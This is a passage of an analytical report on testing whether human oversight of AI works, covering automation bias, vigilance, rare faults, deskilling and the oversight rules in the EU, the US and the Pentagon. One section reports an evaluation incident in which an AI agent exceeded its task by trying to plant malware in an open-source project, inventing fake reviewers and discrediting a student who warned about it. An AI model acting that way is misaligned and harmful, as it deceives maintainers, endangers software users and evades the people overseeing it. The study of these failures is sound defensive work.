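Statistics can narrow this down a little. If an event has not occurred in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate is probably below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Here the event is an error that a reviewer catches, so the tool's error rate multiplied by the detection rate should be under 0.3%. If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, the reviewers catch fewer than 15% of its errors. If the reviewers catch 80% of errors, the tool is wrong in fewer than 0.4% of cases. The override logs are identical in both cases, so they can't show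 whether a hospital has reviewers who miss most errors or a tool that rarely makes them.

A log with no overrides would also be odd because attentive reviewers sometimes reject a sound output by mistake. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about ten overrides in 1,000 cases, so a reviewer with none is either extremely accurate or not really reviewing the outputs.

To tell these possibilities apart, the hospital needs to know the right answers. It could have a second radiologist reread a random sample of the approved scans without seeing the tool's output. This is worth doing, but it is slow because errors are rare. If 20 of the 1,000 approved scans are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain two of them on average and has roughly a one in eight chance of containing none.

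The hospital can't solve the problem by expecting more overrides, either. According to Green, European data protection bodies have warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decision may count as solely automated. That gives organisations a reason to want some overrides on record. But a reviewer who rejects 16 of the 1,000 outputs at random will override as many as the good reviewer in the example, and will catch about a third of one error on average. Real overrides can be worse than random ones. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and that they are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

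Daily work can be good evidence, but only if errors happen often and somebody soon finds out which outputs were wrong. A translator who corrects machine translations all day, and whose clients complain about the mistakes that get through, builds up a meaningful record within weeks. Green also mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff had overridden many of the algorithm's errors during their normal work.

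The most dangerous faults are usually the ones staff encounter least often. If the haemorrhage detector attaches a result to the wrong patient once in 50,000 scans, a radiologist who reads 60 scans a shift will encounter the fault about once in 830 shifts. Staff may never use some procedures, such as switching the tool off, in normal operation.

### Why old evidence expires

Even a hospital that had good evidence last year may not have it today, although the certificate on file is unchanged. If a fifth of a team leaves each year, only about half of those who passed a test three years ago are still there. The provider may have updated the tool, so the remaining staff may be looking for errors it no longer makes. Automation can also weaken the skills that oversight depends on, because people who seldom do a task unaided get worse at it.

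Some abilities last better than others. A radiologist who reads scans every day practices spotting bleeds, but hardly ever practices running the department after its AI tool has failed.

Overseers whose skills are intact can still fail under pressure. Fatigue, workload and trust in the machine all affect what they catch. In an experiment with 40 clinicians reading knee scans, cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. A test of a rested team in calm conditions is therefore weak evidence of how the team will perform when it is tired or overloaded.

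Exercises have the same limit as documents here: a pass loses weight as the people, the likely faults or the conditions change.

### When an exercise is theatre

The invented figure of 82% depends on only 20% of non-working arrangements passing the exercise. An organisation can easily design an exercise that nearly everybody passes. It can announce the date, choose its best staff, let them practise the exact scenario and mark them generously. Suppose that 90% of working arrangements and 80% of non-working ones pass. A pass then raises the inspector's confidence from 50% to 53%, the same increase as the paperwork gave.

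In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power gives a general reason to expect this. From the early 1980s, auditing spread rapidly in Britain and North America, beyond company accounts into medicine, technology and teaching. Power traces the growth to political demands for accountability and argues that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver. An organisation facing an audit has an incentive to make itself easy to audit, which may have little to do with doing its work well. Critics have questioned how such effects would persist and change. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers them with a model in which making an audit trail itself shapes the organisation. For example, radiologists whose hospital keeps scores on them could learn to recognise test cases and relax on everything else.

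The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness (or Pretending)* describes operators at a US nuclear plant who rehearsed in a simulator before an important test. Some of them did not take part in the test two days later, and their stand-ins had to perform it without practice. The plant had also assigned colleagues and supervisors to check each step, but the operators performed the steps correctly in the simulator, so the rehearsal gave no evidence about whether the checkers would have noticed a mistake. Likewise, an exercise in which an AI behaves perfectly gives no evidence about whether its overseers would notice a mistake.

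Britain's preparations for a pandemic went wrong at a later stage, after a test had revealed weaknesses. In 2016 the government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe flu pandemic. Its final report, quoted in Dan Peters's *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector*, found that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient" for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. Local councils, which would have had to carry out much of the response, did not receive the lessons. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that when Covid arrived, eight of the 22 recommendations were still incomplete in Scotland, including fitting protective masks properly and expanding social care. The Covid inquiry later found a general failure to learn enough from past exercises and outbreaks, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls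 for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

Cygnus worked as a source of evidence. It was hard enough for the country to do badly, and it identified real weaknesses four years before they mattered, but the follow-up failed. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, extends Clarke's idea to the follow-up stage, arguing that "lessons learned" reports often exist to prove that somebody in authority has done something. An exercise's recommendations are also just written oversight until someone checks whether they have changed what people do.

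The objection that exercises can be done just for show is correct, but it does not justify relying on documents. Clarke's complaint about the oil-spill plans was that officials had approved them without realistic tests. Clarke does not dismiss planning altogether, and Guillén notes that the book includes disasters that realistic planning made less severe. An inspector needs to ask how likely a bad team would have been to fail any given exercise.

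### Green's objection

Green offers a more radical criticism of oversight policies. Beyond the shortage of tests, Green argues, most of the existing evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, and the policies make matters worse by making flawed systems appear safe.

For the first claim, Green draws on studies in which people followed bad algorithmic advice, rejected good advice, or did no better when given an explanation of the algorithm's output. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduced automation bias in some studies but did not remove it. Green sees a deeper difficulty in governments adopting algorithms because they predict better than officials do, then asking the same officials to check the predictions, since judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making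 one.

The second claim is about what happens after a policy puts a person in charge. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning defeats itself, because a tool meant to improve sentencing has no purpose unless it changes some sentences.

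Oversight also shifts blame to the people doing the overseeing. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators, even though the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the investigators could have been more careful, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such a system.

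Green therefore wants to put the burden of proof on institutions. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would weigh how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual discretion. It would then need evidence that people can oversee the algorithm, first from laboratory experiments on members of the public and then from experiments on the officials who would use it. Until the agency provides that evidence, Green would have everyone assume that the oversight does not work. The public or an elected body would have to approve the written case, and the agency would keep monitoring the oversight after adoption.

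On the first claim, Green is right that nobody should presume oversight to be effective, but testing can show whether it is in a given case. Studies of judges and police cannot settle whether two particular radiologists can catch a particular fault, and Green accepts that how far oversight can improve is an open empirical question. Green's evidence is also strongest for predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The overseer cannot see the right answer to these at the time, while a radiologist can look at the scan.

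An inspector who starts from Green's presumption needs more evidence to conclude that oversight works. If the inspector initially gives oversight a 20% chance of working, one passed exercise raises that chance to only 53% under the invented figures used earlier. A second, independent pass, perhaps with different staff and a different fault, would raise it to about 84%.

Little currently obliges an organisation to supply such evidence. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does. An insurer or a hospital's partners could write Green's burden of proof into a contract now by asking for test results along with the procedures.

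Testing cannot resolve the second claim, and success could make the problem worse. Green argues that the more effective the oversight, the harder it becomes to object to the system itself or to hold its owners to account. Managers could also use a passed test against the overseer, by saying after an accident that the operator had proved able to prevent it. The Tempe operator had completed her training and won an award. An organisation can reduce this risk by treating the result as a finding about the staffing, tools and workload it provided, as well as about the person. Using the system at all needs a separate justification. If Detroit's investigators caught every false match, they would pass any test of oversight, but the city's residents could still object to having the police scan their faces.

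## How pressure changes what overseers do

On a real shift, overseers may be short of time, overloaded with cases, bored, out of practice, or reluctant to contradict the AI or their boss. They may also go for weeks without seeing a fault. These pressures work in different ways, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Short time

Experiments only partly support the expectation that hurried overseers rely more on an AI's answer. The expectation arises because an overseer with a close deadline gathers less evidence before deciding, and accepting an answer that is already on the screen takes almost no time.

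In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people in a laboratory either 9 seconds or 4.5 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone and others had an automated aid. When the aid gave its advice before the person inspected the image, the shorter time reduced performance both for people with the aid and for those working alone. When the advice came after the person's own inspection, the shorter time reduced performance only for those working alone. In most conditions, people using the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone.

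*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their performance overall, but they abandoned correct estimates of their own for wrong advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it appeared to make them more serious, because hurried experts relied more heavily on the bad advice. With 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on frequency.

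Time pressure lowers accuracy fairly reliably, but researchers have not settled whether it also makes people defer to the AI more often. The order in which people see information also matters. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the AI's result is doing a different task from one who sees the AI's result first, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

### Heavy volume

A higher volume of cases leaves less time for each one and also changes how people check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers, held in July and August 2025, about how they oversee software agents. These agents are AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks with little supervision.

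Most of the developers never actively followed an agent's reasoning while it worked. They put their effort into instructions and planning beforehand, and into reviewing the finished code. But there was so much code that many replaced a full review with something quicker. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. These shortcuts can fail without warning, because an agent can depart from its plan and tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for.

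Corrections add to the developer's workload, because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others, and the developer then has to review everything again. If a developer reads 400 lines of code an hour and the agent submits 2,000 lines, one careful reading takes five hours. Rereading everything after each of three rounds of fixes brings the total to 20 hours, so a developer with only one afternoon will skim.

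One developer still read and approved every line despite the volume, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. Others deliberately reviewed prototypes less carefully, since mistakes there do little harm. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The study is good evidence of how people review under load, but it did not measure how many faults they miss.

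Other duties can reduce how many failures an overseer detects. In the laboratory study *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple flight simulator. In one experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for engine malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than those whose routine alternated between higher and lower reliability. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very well in both conditions. An exercise that frees a radiologist from phone calls and urgent consultations may therefore remove the conditions that cause misses.

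### Rare faults

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. When tools were that rare, the volunteers tended to give up before they had searched long enough to find one.

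Signal detection theory explains much of this. An overseer has some ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, called *sensitivity*, and some standard for how much evidence justifies an alarm, called a *criterion*. Someone who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should raise the alarm when the evidence favours a fault by more than this ratio:

threshold = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

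Here *p* is the share of outputs that are faulty. If half are faulty and both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1, so any evidence that favours a fault is enough to raise an alarm. If 1% are faulty, the threshold is 99. A volunteer who misses rare tools may therefore be behaving sensibly by the standards of the experiment. In a hospital, where missing a bleed is far worse than checking a scan again, the same caution about raising alarms could be disastrous. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 even when only 1% of outputs are faulty.

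A change of criterion can have a large effect even when sensitivity stays the same. In the standard model, which uses two overlapping bell curves, a reviewer might catch 84% of faults and wrongly reject 16% of sound outputs. With a stricter criterion for rejecting outputs, the same reviewer would catch 50% of faults and wrongly reject about 2% of sound outputs. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that a shift in criterion accounted for the misses. Several attempts to persuade people to use a better criterion failed, but short bursts of retraining with frequent targets and full feedback worked.

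In contrast, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of the extra misses on rare targets disappeared when people could take back their previous answer (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*). Many of those misses had apparently been slips by people used to pressing "no". But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder images resembling packed bags, people still missed many rare targets even though they could correct themselves (*Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*).

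The best evidence from real work comes from breast screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers. The later session also differed in that a false alarm would not have sent a real woman for more tests. Even so, a hospital that tested its staff only in such a session would have badly underestimated how many cancers they missed in practice.

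These experiments used images, but people overseeing an AI system may be checking text, code or decisions about people. The mechanism should also apply to those tasks, though the size of the effect may differ. If it does apply, improving an AI system makes its remaining faults harder to catch, because overseers have far less reason to expect a fault from a tool that is wrong once in a thousand cases than from one that is wrong once in ten.

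### Long monitoring

Attention also declines over time, even when the rate of faults stays the same. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move in steps round a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each of the later half hours. Researchers have reproduced this decline many times, mostly in similarly dull tasks.

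It is less clear how far the decline extends to skilled work. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in England's breast screening programme, where two people read each mammogram. If readers tire during a batch, two readers who go through it in the same order will both be least alert for the same women. The researchers therefore had the second reader go through some batches in reverse. The trial covered 46 centres, 360 readers and almost 1.2 million women. Reversing the order made no detectable difference. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of the women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one.

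The readers may still have become less alert, but any decline was too small for the reversal to help. Reading mammograms is active work, with a decision every minute or so and breaks between batches. A safety driver like the one in Tempe has much less to do, so Mackworth's dial is probably a better model for that job. Overseers who watch an AI agent run for hours may be more like the driver. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study mostly did not face this problem because they did not watch at all.

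### Deference to the machine

Automation bias can occur even when overseers have plenty of time and few cases. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, attribute it to technical, psychological, social and normative causes whose interaction makes it hard to combat. They also point to a mismatch in the Act, which makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace.

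Experience only partly protects overseers against automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which is on the EDPS's list, compared 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. When the supposed AI suggested the right category for a mammogram, all three groups chose correctly in about 80% of cases. When it suggested the wrong one, accuracy fell to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and 46% among the most experienced.

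Training people to use AI does not remove the effect either. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had completed a course in using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

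Pilots make similar mistakes. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum commentary, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking. They made these errors about 55% of the time, although the information they needed was available.

Some researchers have tested for automation bias and found none. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. People followed an algorithm's prediction no more than the same prediction from a human expert. This is consistent with the medical studies, which compared good advice with bad. Together, the studies suggest that people readily follow bad advice, and that it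 may matter little whether the advice comes from a machine.

Overseers who lack the relevant knowledge can hardly avoid deferring to the AI. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study had to trust the agent whenever it used an unfamiliar code library. Another reviewed every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, found that the lines "looked legit", and released the feature. A log would correctly record a full review, but somebody new to a language is unlikely to recognise subtler errors in it.

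### Deference to superiors

An overseer may see a fault and say nothing because a senior person wants to go ahead. The best-known experiment tested nurses rather than overseers of AI. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, Hofling and colleagues (1966) had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses on duty and order twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Twenty-one set out to give it, and an observer stopped them.

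Rank and Jacobson (1977) got nearly the opposite result in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*. The nurses knew the drug and could consult colleagues, and only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Both samples are small, and nurses' attitudes to doctors may have changed in the decade between the studies. But the difference suggests that people stand up to authority more easily when they know the subject and can ask someone else. An exercise may therefore make a team look weaker than it is if the overseer works alone on unfamiliar material, or stronger than it is if nobody senior pushes for the wrong decision.

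### Loss of skill through disuse

Overseers' skills can also fade. The World Economic Forum commentary argues that better AI speeds this up because people hand over more of the work.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the tool was introduced. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

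| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance. The bottom row shows that even with the AI running, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months before. The obvious explanation for the unaided drop is that doctors had come to rely on the tool to draw their attention to growths, but if only their unaided skill had changed, one would expect the tool to have kept the rate at least as high as before. Perhaps the patients were healthier, the clinics were busier, or the doctors searched less actively whether the tool was on or off. The study was observational, so it can't separate these explanations.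 A change of habit seems more plausible than a loss of skill, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations.

Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation taken away. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, though they seldom did so at work. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and working out what to do next. For a hospital whose haemorrhage detector is off, the equivalent is deciding which of 60 waiting scans to read first.

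### The false report about a Chinese ship

Several of these pressures occurred at once in the spring of 2026, during the United States' war with Iran. In the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) described an intelligence report that circulated across the US military and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The account below is based solely on CNN's reporting, which relied on four unnamed sources.

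According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, an intelligence analyst asked a chatbot about data related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public material and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to put the conclusion into the standard format, and sent the report up the chain of command. Commanders treated it as accurate and prepared to board the ship. According to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The operation stopped, and the ship sailed on.

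People had at least three chances to catch the error. The analyst, the only person who certainly knew that the claim came from a chatbot, could have compared it with the manifest. The commanders could have asked for the underlying evidence, but the report looked like any other. In terms of the four conditions for effective oversight, they had causal power but lacked epistemic access, because nothing in the report showed that they were checking an AI's output. Officials finally caught the error by examining where the claim had come from.

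Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the analyst's mistake an apparent textbook case of automation bias, but notes that CNN's report does not make clear exactly how officials discovered the error. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crisis simulations at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from. On this view, the AI made an old weakness worse, and a unit that had always traced claims to their sources would probably have caught the error early.

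Nobody outside the military can tell how much of the failure was due to wartime urgency, workload or trust in the machine, or whether the final check was routine or lucky. The safeguard worked, though late, if the rules require officials to re-examine the intelligence before any boarding, but if one official happened to have doubts, the outcome depended on that person being on duty. CNN's sources support the second explanation, since they said that comparable errors had happened before and that the services have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when choosing targets. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy covers weapon systems, which do not include an analyst's chatbot. Two days before CNN published its story, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than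 humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, a volunteer overseer did better under deliberate pressure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* states that it ran the challenge 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations.

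In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, and maintainers decide which to accept. The agent researched the project's maintainers, submitted its change and created false identities to press for approval. WorkOS's *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026) quotes the Institute's anonymised recreation of a comment from one of these identities. The supposed user complained of daily crashes, claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing harmful, and urged the maintainer to accept it.

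The comment combined urgency with false agreement from a second reviewer. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers, which is reasonable only if the answers are independent. Here, the same agent was responsible for both the code and the praise for it.

The maintainer refused the change with outside help. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the contribution contained malware, and that the agent then used a separate account to discredit the student. AISI adds that a member of the public who suspected the code had opened it in a secure, isolated environment. Because this person could point to what the code did, the maintainer had more to go on than two strangers' opinions.

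The maintainer also had an advantage over the commanders, because a proposed change stays out of a project until someone accepts it. A doubtful or busy maintainer can do nothing. In the ship episode, preparations for a boarding were already under way, and somebody had to step in to stop them. The radiologist is in the commanders' position whenever the AI tool's result goes forward unless someone objects. A test should keep the real job's default, since overseers who only have to withhold approval may do much better than those who have to step in.

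The Institute's own staff were also overseers, and their record is mixed. The unsanctioned behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. On the morning of the 28th, a general security alert picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended all the runs within an hour. The Institute admits that it had not reconsidered the risks of open internet access fast enough as models improved, and it is now introducing real-time monitoring.

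AISI found no real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. One refusal is not enough to estimate how often maintainers refuse. Both episodes are also near misses that became public after someone caught the error, so they can't be used to estimate how often people miss one.

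### Building the pressures into a test

A tester cannot reproduce everything, and should begin with the pressures that are both well supported by evidence and present in the job.

| Pressure | State of the evidence | What a realistic test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Short time | Lower accuracy in experiments; mixed results on whether people defer more often | The real deadline, with the AI's output appearing when it does at work |
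| Heavy volume | A laboratory simulation and interviews; few measurements from real workplaces | A full caseload and the overseer's other duties |
| Rare faults | Well established for visual search, with support from one clinical study | Faults rare enough that overseers do not expect them |
| Long monitoring | Well established for dull laboratory tasks; doubtful for active expert work | Faults late in a shift as well as early |
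| Deference to the machine | Well established that wrong advice misleads even experts | Plausible errors after a long run of correct outputs |
| Deference to superiors | Small, old experiments with conflicting results | A senior person who wants the wrong decision, and the usual chance to consult others |
| Disuse | One observational study of doctors and a small simulator study of pilots | A period of work with the AI switched off |

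Most of the experiments vary one pressure at a time, so it is unknown whether a tired overseer with a heavy caseload and an impatient superior does only as badly as the separate effects would predict, or much worse. The simplest way to reproduce the combination of pressures overseers face is to test them during real shifts, if the tester can keep a staged fault from harming anyone.

Rarity is the hardest condition to reproduce because it makes a test slow. If a radiologist reads 60 scans a shift and the tester makes one in 200 faulty, it takes 4,000 scans, or about 67 shifts, to present 20 faults. A tester who needs an answer within a week has to use more frequent faults. The result is still useful, but the hospital should treat it as a probable upper limit on the share of faults radiologists catch in normal work. If they miss 12% of the faults when half of the scans are faulty, they will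 probably miss more on an ordinary night.

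## Which rules require oversight to be tested

A realistic test of overseers can take weeks of staff time and may produce an embarrassing result, so organisations have little reason to run one unless a rule obliges them to. Laws, standards and government policies make five kinds of demand about human oversight:

1. *name* an overseer;
2. *document* a procedure;
3. *train* the people who will carry it out;
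4. *assess* the arrangement, by whatever method the organisation chooses;
5. *demonstrate* performance in a test that the overseers can fail.

Rules that require organisations to name overseers, document oversight and train staff produce written oversight. A required assessment may produce evidence that people can oversee the AI or just another document, depending on the method. A required demonstration is stronger because the people who do the job must take part, the pass mark is set beforehand, and failure has a consequence. For example, a hospital could meet an assessment requirement by watching its radiologists for an afternoon and writing "satisfactory". A demonstration requirement could require the hospital to stop using its haemorrhage detector if the radiologists correct fewer than 90% of the bleeds it misses in a test.

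### The AI Act's testing duty

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. This tests the AI system, so the company that sells the haemorrhage detector might have to show that it finds 95% of bleeds, but the article sets no score for the radiologists who check its results.

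The duty arguably goes further, because the provider's tests must also ensure that the system complies with the other requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. A strict reading would require the provider to give faulty results to representative radiologists and count how many they catch, while a lenient one would only require it to show that the screen displays the probability of a bleed and that the override button works.

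The lenient reading has some support. The European Commission's original proposal had very similar wording on testing, and Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, concluded that it would go too far to read that proposal as requiring empirical tests of whether oversight is effective.

Even the demanding reading would not cover the hospital's own staff, because the provider tests the system before selling it, with whichever radiologists it recruits. The hospital's duty to assign competent overseers comes from Article 26, in a different section of the Act. Under Article 9, the provider must consider the training "to be expected by the deployer", so it works from an assumption about how the hospital's staff are trained.

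Two other provisions require paperwork about oversight. Providers must assess in their technical documentation which oversight measures the system needs. When some deployers, including public bodies, assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, they must also describe how they will implement oversight. The Act requires overseers, such as radiologists, to be named and trained, but it does not require them to be tested.

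### The draft European standard

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to follow them, but once the Commission has published a reference to a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A standard on human oversight could therefore influence providers' work more than Article 14 does.

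The German standards institute, DIN, published the English version of the draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and gave 7 October as the end of the public enquiry. The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes "reaction timeframe", "overload and conflict" and "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", none of which Article 14 mentions. It also has separate headings for reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously.

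In the draft's part on automation bias, the first heading is about awareness of the bias, which Article 14 already covers. The second, "Testing for automation bias", goes beyond the article, but the heading alone doesn't show how far. The clause could require a provider to compare people's decisions after good and bad advice or to check an interface against a list of known problems, or it could be only a recommendation. The clause and the next topic both start on page 21, so there is little room for sample sizes or pass marks unless the clause refers to another document for them. The standards bodies can still change the draft in response to comments.

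### US federal rules

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under item MAP 3.5, organisations should have processes for human oversight that are "defined, assessed, and documented" in accordance with their own policies. MAP 3.4 uses the same three verbs for operator proficiency. Both items therefore include assessment, but the framework is voluntary and does not prescribe a method. NIST is more specific in the accompanying playbook, where it suggests that organisations evaluate whether their oversight practices are valid and reliable, and test them again after extensive changes.

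In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which is binding on federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators" so that operators can interpret the AI's output, act on it and manage the risks. The training must be specific to the system and how the agency uses it. Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.

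This is the clearest requirement for assessment in any US civilian rule on AI, and it applies to the people who operate the system. But the memorandum sets no pass mark and lets each agency decide how often to train operators. An agency could assess them by planting errors in their work, or by giving them a ten-question quiz at the end of an online course.

The memorandum requires an agency to safely stop using AI if a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices. An agency that never assessed its operators would have to stop, but one whose operators did badly in the assessment might not, because it would have carried out the required practice. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. Small pilots are exempt under certain conditions, and the practices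 do not bind the intelligence agencies.

The memorandum's reassessment requirements would help keep evidence current. Agencies' impact assessments must include a schedule for reassessing the system and requirements for reassessing it after a significant modification. Such modifications include updates that make earlier evaluations or training misleading to overseers. If an agency applied these requirements to its operators as well as its software, it would have to check after each major update whether its last assessment was still valid.

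The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, comes closer to requiring a demonstration. Its best-known requirement is that weapon systems with autonomous functions allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also go through realistic operational testing, and the armed services must train the operators. Federal law defines operational testing as a field test under "realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use by "typical military users". The tests therefore include people, and bad results can delay or prevent a weapon's deployment.

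Such a test is still a test of the weapon. If a trained crew can't switch off a malfunctioning drone in time, the testers should find a problem with the drone, its controls or its procedures. But the result comes from one crew at one time. The directive does not require later operators to pass regular exams to keep their jobs.

### State laws on frontier AI

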